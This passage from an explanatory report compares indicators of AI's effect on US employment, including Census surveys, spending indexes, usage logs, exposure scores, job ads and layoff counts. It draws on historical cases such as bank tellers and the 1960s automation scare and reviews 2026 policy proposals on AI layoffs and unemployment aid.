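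Ramp argues that its figure is probably too low because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. That is true of Ramp's customers, but they aren't a random sample of American businesses. Of the customers it classes as small, 50.0 percent paid for AI, about twice the Census rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees, so a difference in size can't explain the gap between the two sources. Firms that choose a newer payments company may be more willing to buy new software.

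The index also counts a single subscription the same as a contract for thousands of employees. Among firms that paid for AI in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee and the top 1 percent spent a median of $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Spending per employee is a better guide to which firms might need fewer people. Ramp changed its methods and began to publish this figure in 2026 because, it wrote in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, adoption was "rapidly approaching 100%", although its own index was below 56 percent months later.

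Spending has a different flaw, which is that it depends on prices as well as use. Between late September and late October 2026, a group of Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 8.9 percent and the number of tokens they used by 37.1 percent, so spending grew only about a quarter as fast as use.

### Usage logs

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, in far more detail than any survey provides. The Anthropic Economic Index uses a language model to match a sample of conversations with Claude to tasks in the US government's catalog of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data in their payroll study.

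AI companies' usage logs record conversations, but the companies usually don't know what jobs their users have. A student who asks for help with a spreadsheet may therefore add to the apparent use of AI in accounting. The logs also don't show what happened afterward, such as whether the user's employer hired one fewer accountant.

One company's customers can also change when AI use as a whole does not. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, Anthropic's share of token spending among Ramp's customers rose from 51.3 to 60.5 percent, and OpenAI's fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent. Total spending rose 8.9 percent, so spending on Anthropic's models grew by about 28 percent while spending on OpenAI's fell by about 14 percent. Someone with only one company's records would have concluded that AI use was either growing rapidly or shrinking, depending on the company.

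These weaknesses matter less for finding out which tasks people use AI for. Usage data can show, for example, that a model now drafts most of a team's database queries, which no survey of employers could show. Comparisons over time are riskier because each data release may cover different products, customers and models.

### Exposure scores

The most influential exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People and the language model GPT-4 sorted tasks into three groups: those where a language model alone could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality, those where it could do so only with additional software built around it, and those where it could not do so even with that software.

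One common version of the score gives full weight to tasks in the first group and half weight to those that need more software. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are in the first group, four need more software and three are not exposed. Its score is then

(3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to AI, and that about 19 percent had at least half. A task that takes half as long still needs someone to do it, so an exposure score of 0.5 does not mean half of the jobs will disappear. The ratings date from early 2023, before companies had useful AI agents, and do not account for cost, regulation or whether an employer wants the product.

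People use AI for far fewer tasks than it is rated as able to speed up. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared the ratings with how people used Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but people had made substantial use of Claude for only 33 percent. Some of the difference exists because people also use other companies' models, but surveys of firms show a similar pattern. In May 2026, only 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI at all, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

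Measures of exposure and adoption can give opposite results. Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes online professional profiles and job advertisements, finds slower employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI. But its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also reports that firms that adopted AI expanded their workforces by 27 percent more than other firms. Both can be true if many employers stop hiring for exposed jobs before they use AI and growing companies adopt it early. The adopters were already growing faster, so the 27 percent figure doesn't measure AI's effect.

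Revelio finds that adopters gained junior staff too, by 6 percent relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9 percent loss, and Revelio copied their method of identifying adopters. Because the two studies define adoption in nearly the same way, the disagreement must come from the firms, the dates or the adjustments for earlier growth, and neither number should be trusted alone.

*AI & Jobs*, a review by the advocacy group TechEquity, examined 28 widely cited studies of AI and employment. Thirteen concluded that AI was displacing or would displace many workers, and more than half of those had asked an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity objects that neither a model nor a non-expert can judge this reliably, that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and that employers don't always replace a worker when a machine could do the work.

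All three objections are sound when someone reads a score as a forecast. They are weaker against studies, such as the payroll research, that use scores only to sort occupations and then count jobs. Errors in the scores usually make a real effect look smaller in these studies, though the results can still be misleading if high-scoring jobs were declining for other reasons.

### Job advertisements

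Employers advertise before they hire, so a change in demand can appear in job advertisements months before it appears in employment counts. Revelio Labs compares the number of advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the number in the least exposed fifth, relative to October 2022. The gap was −40 percent in July 2026 and had narrowed to −29 percent by September.

Suppose each group had 100 advertisements in October 2022 and the least exposed group still had 100 in 2026. By these percentages, the most exposed group would have had 60 in July and 71 in September, a rise of 18 percent in two months. Demand for office workers rarely changes that fast. A reader who saw only the July figure would have judged the trend very differently from one who saw only September's.

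Several things could have narrowed the gap without any change in AI's effect. Seasonal hiring differs between occupations, and Revelio's method removes only the seasonal pattern they all share. Employers of cleaners and drivers may have advertised fewer jobs, which would narrow the gap even without a recovery in office jobs. Or the July figure may have been unusually low by chance. Two readings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they show that a single month's gap is a poor basis for a claim about jobs.

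AI can also distort job postings as an indicator of hiring. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Matching Efficiency*, Emma Wiles and John Horton describe an experiment in which a large online job market offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their advertisement. Those employers were about a fifth more likely to post a job, but the offer did not lead to more hires. The effort of writing an advertisement had discouraged employers who were not very serious about hiring.

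If such tools spread, the number of advertisements will rise faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a company used to post 100 advertisements to hire 50 people, and now posts 120 to hire the same 50. Its advertisements have risen by 20 percent, but its hiring hasn't changed. The same increase among employers in exposed occupations would more than account for Revelio's narrowing from −40 to −29 percent. An increase that large probably didn't happen within two months, but over several years it could hide much of a fall in hiring.

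By Revelio's count, the ratio of job advertisements to hires has been rising for six years. The rise began before ChatGPT, so AI didn't start it. Revelio matches each advertisement to hires at the same company during the month it appears and the next five, so each month's ratio is provisional for half a year.

Job advertisements for people to build AI into a firm's work can also indicate adoption. Revelio counted 17 percent fewer newly adopting firms in September 2026 than in July. Over roughly the same weeks, the share of businesses using AI in the Census survey rose from about 22 to 24 percent. These findings are compatible because the number of firms using AI grows as long as more start than stop, even if fewer start each month.

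### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some companies cite AI as the reason when they announce layoffs, which seems to make estimating the cause unnecessary. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts American employers announce each month by the reason they give. In its 2025 count, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million cuts.

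The count includes all the job cuts that employers announced, whether or not they carried them out. It omits unannounced layoffs at small firms and doesn't subtract new hires elsewhere in the same company. It is also very small compared with ordinary turnover, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts. "We are using AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people in 2021", and TechEquity says that some companies that blamed AI in public gave other reasons in their financial filings. A company that has just spent heavily on AI may also want to show that the investment is saving money.

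New York State has tried to track layoffs caused by automation more carefully. Employers there must notify the state before a large layoff, and in March 2025 the state added a box to the form for employers to tick if their reasons included technological innovation or automation. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the about 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. These companies included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both spoken publicly about AI making their work more efficient.

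Employers have an incentive to attribute layoffs to automation in press releases, so Challenger's count is probably too high for the companies it covers. New York's official form gives them the opposite incentive, because ticking the automation box brings no benefit and may bring bad publicity. A manager who cut staff for several reasons can also honestly believe that automation wasn't one of them, so New York's count of zero is probably too low.

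Businesses are under less pressure to report either job gains or job losses from AI when they answer the Census Bureau, because their answers are confidential. The Bureau has twice asked them how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent.

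These answers are reasonable evidence that few employers had cut staff because of AI by early 2026. They can't show how many jobs were involved, since a firm that cut one job counts the same as a firm that cut a thousand. A business that decided not to replace two clerks who retired might report no effect.

In the Census supplement, firms that used AI in many parts of the business and had invested in changing their operations were more likely to report a fall in employment, a pattern the averages hide. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for this, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no significant difference. Most adopters (57 percent) used AI in three or fewer business functions. The link between reorganization and falling employment fits the long delay between buying a machine and reorganizing work around it. It also suggests that the number of firms that have reorganized would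 be a better warning of job losses than the number that use AI. But firms reported their reorganization and their employment changes at the same time, in the same survey, so nobody yet knows whether reorganization predicts later cuts.

All layoff counts also miss people employers never hired, so the counts could stay at zero while the gap among young workers in the payroll records widened.

### Productivity by sector

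If AI were replacing labor in an industry, output per hour should rise, so productivity data can help separate automation from other causes of job losses. Suppose an industry cuts its hours by 4 percent. If its output grew by 2 percent over the same period, output per hour rose by about 6 percent, and something must have saved labor. If output also fell by 4 percent, output per hour didn't change, and demand probably just fell. Output per hour in warehousing fell along with employment after 2022, so by this measure the job losses there aren't evidence of automation.

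Productivity data alone are not enough to predict whether jobs will rise or fall. Output per software developer has grown quickly, and so has the number of developers. The data are not enough to attribute a productivity gain to AI either, because an industry's output per hour also rises when its least productive firms close.

Productivity is also a slow and noisy signal. In the worker survey of May 2026, workers' estimates of the time AI saved them added up to 2.2 percent of all working hours. If they had turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour would have risen by about 2.2 percent in total, or roughly 0.6 percent for each year since ChatGPT appeared. Ordinary changes in demand can easily move an industry's productivity by more than that in a year.

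Some of the saved time probably produced nothing that the statistics record. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not changed productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Early spending on reorganization can also lower measured productivity before it rises, as the J-curve implies. Statisticians have no good measure of output in hospitals, banks and schools, where much of the exposed work is done.

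Executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. These forecasts can be tested, but payroll counts in 2029 alone won't show which group was right, because both predicted AI's effect on employment rather than total employment.

### Ranking the indicators

An indicator that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. The Census survey is the best for tracking the spread of AI because it is large and frequent, as long as figures from before November 2025 aren't compared with later ones. Worker surveys are second best for this purpose, but they are better at measuring how heavily people use AI. Card payments and usage logs are more detailed, but they cover only the customers of particular companies.

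Records of hiring by age and occupation give a better early sign of harm than any indicator in this section, though small surveys can't supply them. Job advertisements give a faster signal but are much less reliable. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are available promptly but miss most of what matters. The Census Bureau has asked about AI's effect on jobs only twice.

None of the indicators can establish cause alone. Doing so requires data on who uses AI, linked to employment records for the same people or firms, as researchers did with survey answers in Denmark. The last column therefore ranks each indicator by how much it would add to such a comparison. Exposure scores rank below every direct measure of use, and employers' explanations for layoffs rank last. Research based on share prices, such as the study of AI agents, isn't ranked because it doesn't measure AI use.

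| Indicator | Tracking spread | Spotting harm early | Estimating cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worker surveys | 2 | – | 1 |
| Card-spending indexes | 3 | – | 3 |
| AI companies' usage logs | 4 | – | 4 |
| Exposure scores | – | – | 5 |
| Payroll records of hiring | – | 1 | needed as the outcome |
| Job advertisements | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | – | 3 | 8 |
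| Productivity by sector | – | 5 | 6 |

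## How measurement windows have misled policy

Politicians have used the history of bank tellers to argue both that machines destroy jobs and that they don't. Accurate counts can support either view, depending on the years compared. The table applies different start and end dates to the counts of tellers, typesetters and telephone operators given earlier.

| Occupation | Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
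|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 1970–2010 | 250,000 | 550,000 | +120% |
| | 1980–2010 | 500,000 | 550,000 | +10% |
| | 2007–2020 | 608,000 | 424,000 | −30% |
| | 1970–2025 | 250,000 | 339,000 | +36% |
| | 1980–2025 | 500,000 | 339,000 | −32% |
| Typesetters | 1920–1930 | 140,000 | 184,000 | +31% |
| | 1930–1960 | 184,000 | 183,000 | −1% |
| | 1960–1970 | 183,000 | 163,000 | −11% |
| | 1920–1970 | 140,000 | 163,000 | +16% |
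| Operators in the telephone industry | 1920–1930 | 135,000 | 182,000 | +35% |
| | 1930–1940 | 182,000 | 153,000 | −16% |
| | 1920–1940 | 135,000 | 153,000 | +13% |

The number of tellers rose by 36 percent between 1970 and 2025 but fell by 32 percent between 1980 and 2025, so moving the start date by ten years reverses the result. For typesetters, the end date matters more. Comparing only the counts for 1920 and 1970 shows modest growth and misses that the trade had started to shrink.

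### Five choices that mislead

Ending a study too early can make a technology look better or worse for employment than it is. An 1895 survey of 15 New York printing offices showed that they had lost 36 percent of their printers, but such offices had probably regained the jobs by 1900. A study of bank tellers that ended in 2010 would have shown a small gain in jobs since 1980, but 38 percent of teller jobs were gone by 2025.

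Measuring from an unusual peak exaggerates job losses. American warehouses had 1.5 percent fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2022, at the end of the pandemic boom, but 52 percent more than in 2019. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. This may exaggerate the decline, because the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when companies may have been unusually willing to take beginners. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole, which is evidence against an economy-wide boom in beginners' jobs, but technology and finance could still have had one.

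A study that leaves out a recession misses job losses that employers postpone until business is bad, a pattern Jaimovich and Siu found in routine occupations. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 clerks through six years of growth, cuts 150 in a recession and never replaces them. A study of only the years before the recession, or only the years after it, would find no loss. A study of the recession alone would find the loss but couldn't show whether the jobs would come back, as many printing jobs did after the 1890s.

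Counting only the total hides large losses in small groups. The number of American telephone operators, including those at switchboards in hotels, hospitals and other businesses, fell by only 5 percent in the 1930s. But the number of operators who were young women, the group telephone companies had mainly hired, fell by about 60 percent.

Tracking an occupation instead of the people in it can overstate or understate job losses. When a bank promotes a teller to "universal banker", the count of tellers falls although nobody has lost work. In the 1930s, the number of older operators in the telephone industry rose by about half, yet more than half of the older operators who lost their jobs to dial switching were no longer working ten years later.

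### Two lessons from the same tellers

In June 2011, when unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, President Obama said in an interview that businesses had become "much more efficient with a lot fewer workers". His examples were bank customers using a cash machine instead of a teller and airline passengers checking in at a kiosk. Conversable Economist later responded with Bessen's figures, which showed that the number of tellers had held steady or risen slightly as cash machines spread.

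That reply was fair about the previous thirty years, but the number of tellers had already begun to fall when Obama spoke. Neither period supports his larger point that this kind of efficiency helped explain the shortage of jobs in 2011. Banks lost at most about 58,000 teller jobs between 2007 and 2010. Even if cash machines had caused the whole loss, it would have been a tiny part of the more than eight million jobs the country lost in the recession.

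Vice President JD Vance drew the opposite lesson in a 2025 interview with The New York Times, saying that the United States had more bank tellers than it did when the cash machine was created. This is true if we compare the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025 with Bessen's for 1970. But Bessen's early figures probably come from census records, and the Census Bureau's survey showed 248,195 tellers in 2024, almost the same number as in 1970. Nearly all the growth came before cash machines were common.

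Technology companies have an interest in the optimistic version. *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), published by CCIA, one of their trade associations, follows teller employment to 2010 and concludes that the evidence supports "cautious optimism" about AI. It acknowledges the later decline but attributes it to mobile banking, "a different innovation entirely". That distinction is reasonable when judging the cash machine, but it is less useful to a legislator deciding whether bank workers will need help, because they lost work to the next technology anyway. The same could happen with AI if chatbots do not reduce employment but agents do.

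### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, according to Conversable Economist (2014). That May, President Kennedy told Congress that mass unemployment in prosperous times "would be intolerable". *MDTA*, Kremen's history for the Labor Department, recounts that within a week he sent Congress a bill to retrain people who had lost their jobs to automation. He signed the Manpower Development and Training Act on March 15, 1962. Anxiety about technical skills after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was also a motive, according to the Richmond Fed.

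One pessimist pointed out in the magazine Commentary that output had grown by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for displaced, young and unskilled workers. Car, steel, food and clothing companies were raising productivity enough to meet ordinary growth in sales with fewer workers. These industries were mature, so their sales were unlikely to grow enough to replace the lost jobs. In the elasticity formula, e had fallen below 1.

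Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment had already fallen to 5.0 percent. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8 percent, below the 4 percent that the government's economic advisers considered normal.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that faster technological change had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. It blamed demand, which had grown too slowly to keep up with rising productivity and a growing labor force. The commission accepted that particular workers had been displaced, but distinguished this from the general unemployment. Its recommendations included public jobs for people who couldn't find other work and a minimum income for families.

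The choice of dates made the automation scare more convincing. Unemployment rose by 2.1 percentage points between June 1959 and May 1961, just after a recession ended. But it was the same in August 1964 as in June 1959, and by February 1966 it was 1.2 points lower. The pessimists did have evidence from more than one bad year, because unemployment had not returned to its earlier low after the recession of 1957–58 either.

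The main mistake in 1961 was to blame unemployment mostly on automation rather than weak demand. Companies kept automating between 1961 and 1966, yet unemployment fell by almost half as tax cuts and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand. That should not have happened if machines had been the main cause. A longer series of unemployment figures would not have corrected the error in 1961, because the figures fit both explanations until demand recovered.

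The pessimists were closer to right about particular industries. American textile mills and steelworks lost most of their jobs in the following decades, though imports contributed. The commission's national figures also gave no indication of what was happening to typesetters, whose number fell by 11 percent during the 1960s, or by 16 percent if both counts use the 1970 definitions. A reassuring finding about total unemployment can therefore be correct without predicting what will happen in a given trade.

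The retraining act was based partly on the wrong diagnosis, but the money was not necessarily wasted. Within a year, Labor Department researchers noticed that many applicants had very little education or training, whereas the department had expected skilled workers displaced by machines. The program gradually shifted toward helping disadvantaged people, which it could do because it paid for training in general and did not require proof that a machine had taken someone's job.

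### Official forecasts for tellers

Changes in the trend have also misled government forecasters. In June 1982, an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal said that cash machines had extended banking hours without eliminating teller jobs, because banks were opening suburban branches. That was a good guide to the next 25 years. In 2017, the bureau forecast that the number of tellers would fall by about 8 percent by 2026, from 502,700, according to Bankrate's *How bank tellers quietly disappeared from America* (2019). That would have left about 462,000. In its current projections, the bureau puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 33 percent, which is about four times the forecast decline with one year of the forecast period remaining.

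Bankrate reported that the whole 8 percent fall had happened within a year, as the number dropped to 481,490. That is a fall of 4.2 percent, and part of it may be due to a change of data source. The forecasters were wrong about the pace, but the early evidence against them was weaker than it seemed.

The bureau currently projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035, or 1.4 percent a year. Between 2020 and 2025 the number fell by about 4.4 percent a year, if two of the bureau's series are comparable. Banks have recently been opening slightly more branches than they close, so a slowdown is plausible. But the 2017 forecast was also for a gentle decline, and anyone planning training for bank workers should allow for the number again falling faster than forecast.

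### Acting too early and acting too late

A false alarm can do harm even if no law follows. According to CCIA, some prospective doctors reconsidered radiology after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about the specialty. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has since grown from about 260 to more than 400, and hospitals elsewhere have backlogs of scans. People who avoided radiology because of the prediction may have missed a good career, and patients may have waited longer.

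Waiting also does harm, and the harm falls on fewer people. A ten-year study could have shown the harm to older telephone operators only after those women had spent ten years out of work or in worse jobs. The research organization GovAI reviewed six bills in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* and describes the same choice for AI, where overreacting could waste money and preparing too little could leave workers without support. GovAI also doubts that Congress could expand small pilot programs quickly if job losses came fast.

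A simple calculation shows how much proof a government needs. Let p be the probability of large job losses from AI, C the cost of preparing for losses that never come, and L the extra harm from preparing too late. If preparation is well worth its cost whenever the losses do come, a government should act now when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

A government should act when the probability that the threat to jobs is real exceeds 20 percent if acting late would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, but wait until it exceeds 80 percent if the false alarm would do four times as much harm. Nobody has good estimates of that probability or of the harm from acting late, but the harm from a false alarm differs so much between policies that it makes little sense to apply one standard of proof to all of them.

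C is low for better unemployment insurance, because the government pays benefits only if people lose their jobs. In a set of policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states still run their insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. Replacing those systems would help in any recession. C is higher for tax credits that reward companies for keeping workers when they adopt AI. Anthropic supports such credits but acknowledges that they can also keep unproductive firms in business. Rules that slow the use of AI could cost more still if the feared losses never came.

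### Layoff reports and better data

Brookings (2026) called the year's proposals on AI and work "a soup, not a plan". Many would gather information before committing money. The table shows the latest status of the main measures.

| Measure | Main requirement | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | employers tick a box if automation contributed | in force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | layoff notices address any link to AI | in force since October 2026 |
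| California SB 951 | notice of mass layoffs due to AI, with quarterly state totals | signed; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | annual reports from firms with more than 50 employees | passed in June 2026; unsigned in late August |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | major companies and federal agencies report layoffs due to AI | before both houses of Congress |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | new survey questions, a research hub and layoff disclosure | Senate hearing in July 2026 |
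| Workforce Transparency Act | voluntary reports on AI use | in a Senate committee since April 2026 |

Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that as of December 3, New York still had no layoff notice citing AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". In press statements, however, employers blamed AI for many job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. It found few such cuts in the three months before a jump in November, so a reader who looked only at those months could have concluded that AI layoffs were ending.

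New York's other proposal would require employers to report every year, whether or not they had laid anyone off. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says the reports would cover AI's effect on hiring as well as business practices. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

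According to Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version, the Clarity Act would also provide data on changes in hiring. That would be an improvement on layoff notices, but a company can report an avoided hire only if it can estimate how many people it would have hired without AI. Amazon's planners estimated 600,000 avoided hires, and a slightly different assumption would have doubled that number. Employers using different assumptions could all comply honestly with the law and still report figures that can't meaningfully be added together.

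The Workforce Transparency Act would let AI companies and their business customers tell the Labor Department which tasks people use AI for, where, and how that changes. It would not ask why a company cut jobs. According to a summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), participants could also submit up to two years of past data. A company that joined in late 2026 could go back only to late 2024, by which time many workers had used chatbots for two years. Participation would be voluntary, so companies with embarrassing figures could stay out.

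Several witnesses at the July hearing asked for changes that would do more to prevent the five errors. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, proposed linking businesses' survey answers to their later hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Researchers could then vary the dates, count young workers separately and follow people who changed occupation. Carol Rogers, who directs an Indiana research center, asked for standard definitions, which would have prevented much of the confusion over the Census Bureau's adoption figures.

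Displaced workers need financial help as well as information. OnLabor argues from the history of jobs lost to imports that advance notice is valuable but not enough, and that workers displaced by AI should get at least the aid once given to workers displaced by trade.

### Aid that starts when an indicator passes a threshold

Some proposals would avoid a long debate over the evidence by setting the conditions for aid in advance. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would extend the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The bill has only Democratic sponsors, and Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate.

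Anthropic proposes three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. At the second level, for instance, the government would extend benefits and pay people who had exhausted them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but doesn't list the thresholds. Both companies sell AI and might prefer public aid to limits on its use, although Anthropic says that at the second level it would support rules to slow displacement.

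A major advantage of an unemployment threshold is that nobody has to prove AI caused the job losses. A laid-off clerk gets the same help whether she lost her job to software, high interest rates or a shrinking market. Such a rule would have spared Congress the argument over automation in the 1960s.

An unemployment trigger would respond late to the kind of harm that the payroll records suggest. In a workforce of 160 million, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 8.5 percent means 5.6 million more unemployed people. Even if each of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US consider missing had left one person unemployed, the rate would have risen by only 0.9 percentage points. Many of those affected would not count as unemployed. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and underemployment, but uses unemployment as the main trigger.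 It notes that the federal Extended Benefits program can start late and unevenly across states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

A threshold based on hiring of young workers in exposed occupations would trigger aid sooner, but with more false alarms. The gap in job advertisements measured by Revelio Labs narrowed from 40 to 29 percent in two months, so a threshold of 35 percent would have switched aid on in July 2026 and off again by September. Averaging over a year would prevent that but add a delay of several months. Lawmakers would also have to set the starting date. If they measured the decline from early 2022, the end of an unusual hiring boom could be enough to trigger aid.

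Aid for particular groups brings back the problem of proving why someone lost a job. Wyden's bill would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, so someone would have to decide who qualifies. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to a similar idea from OpenAI, aid for "industry-specific displacement", because it resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct federal program for workers who had lost jobs to imports. That program had restrictive eligibility rules. A bank teller could struggle to prove that technology displaced her if her branch closed because of phone banking, a merger and low interest rates together.

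Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would put less weight on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he argues the government should aim for full employment and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. The 1966 commission had also recommended public jobs. Such jobs would help people who had never been hired as well as those who had been laid off, and officials could add more when work was scarce without first working out how much of the shortage AI had caused.
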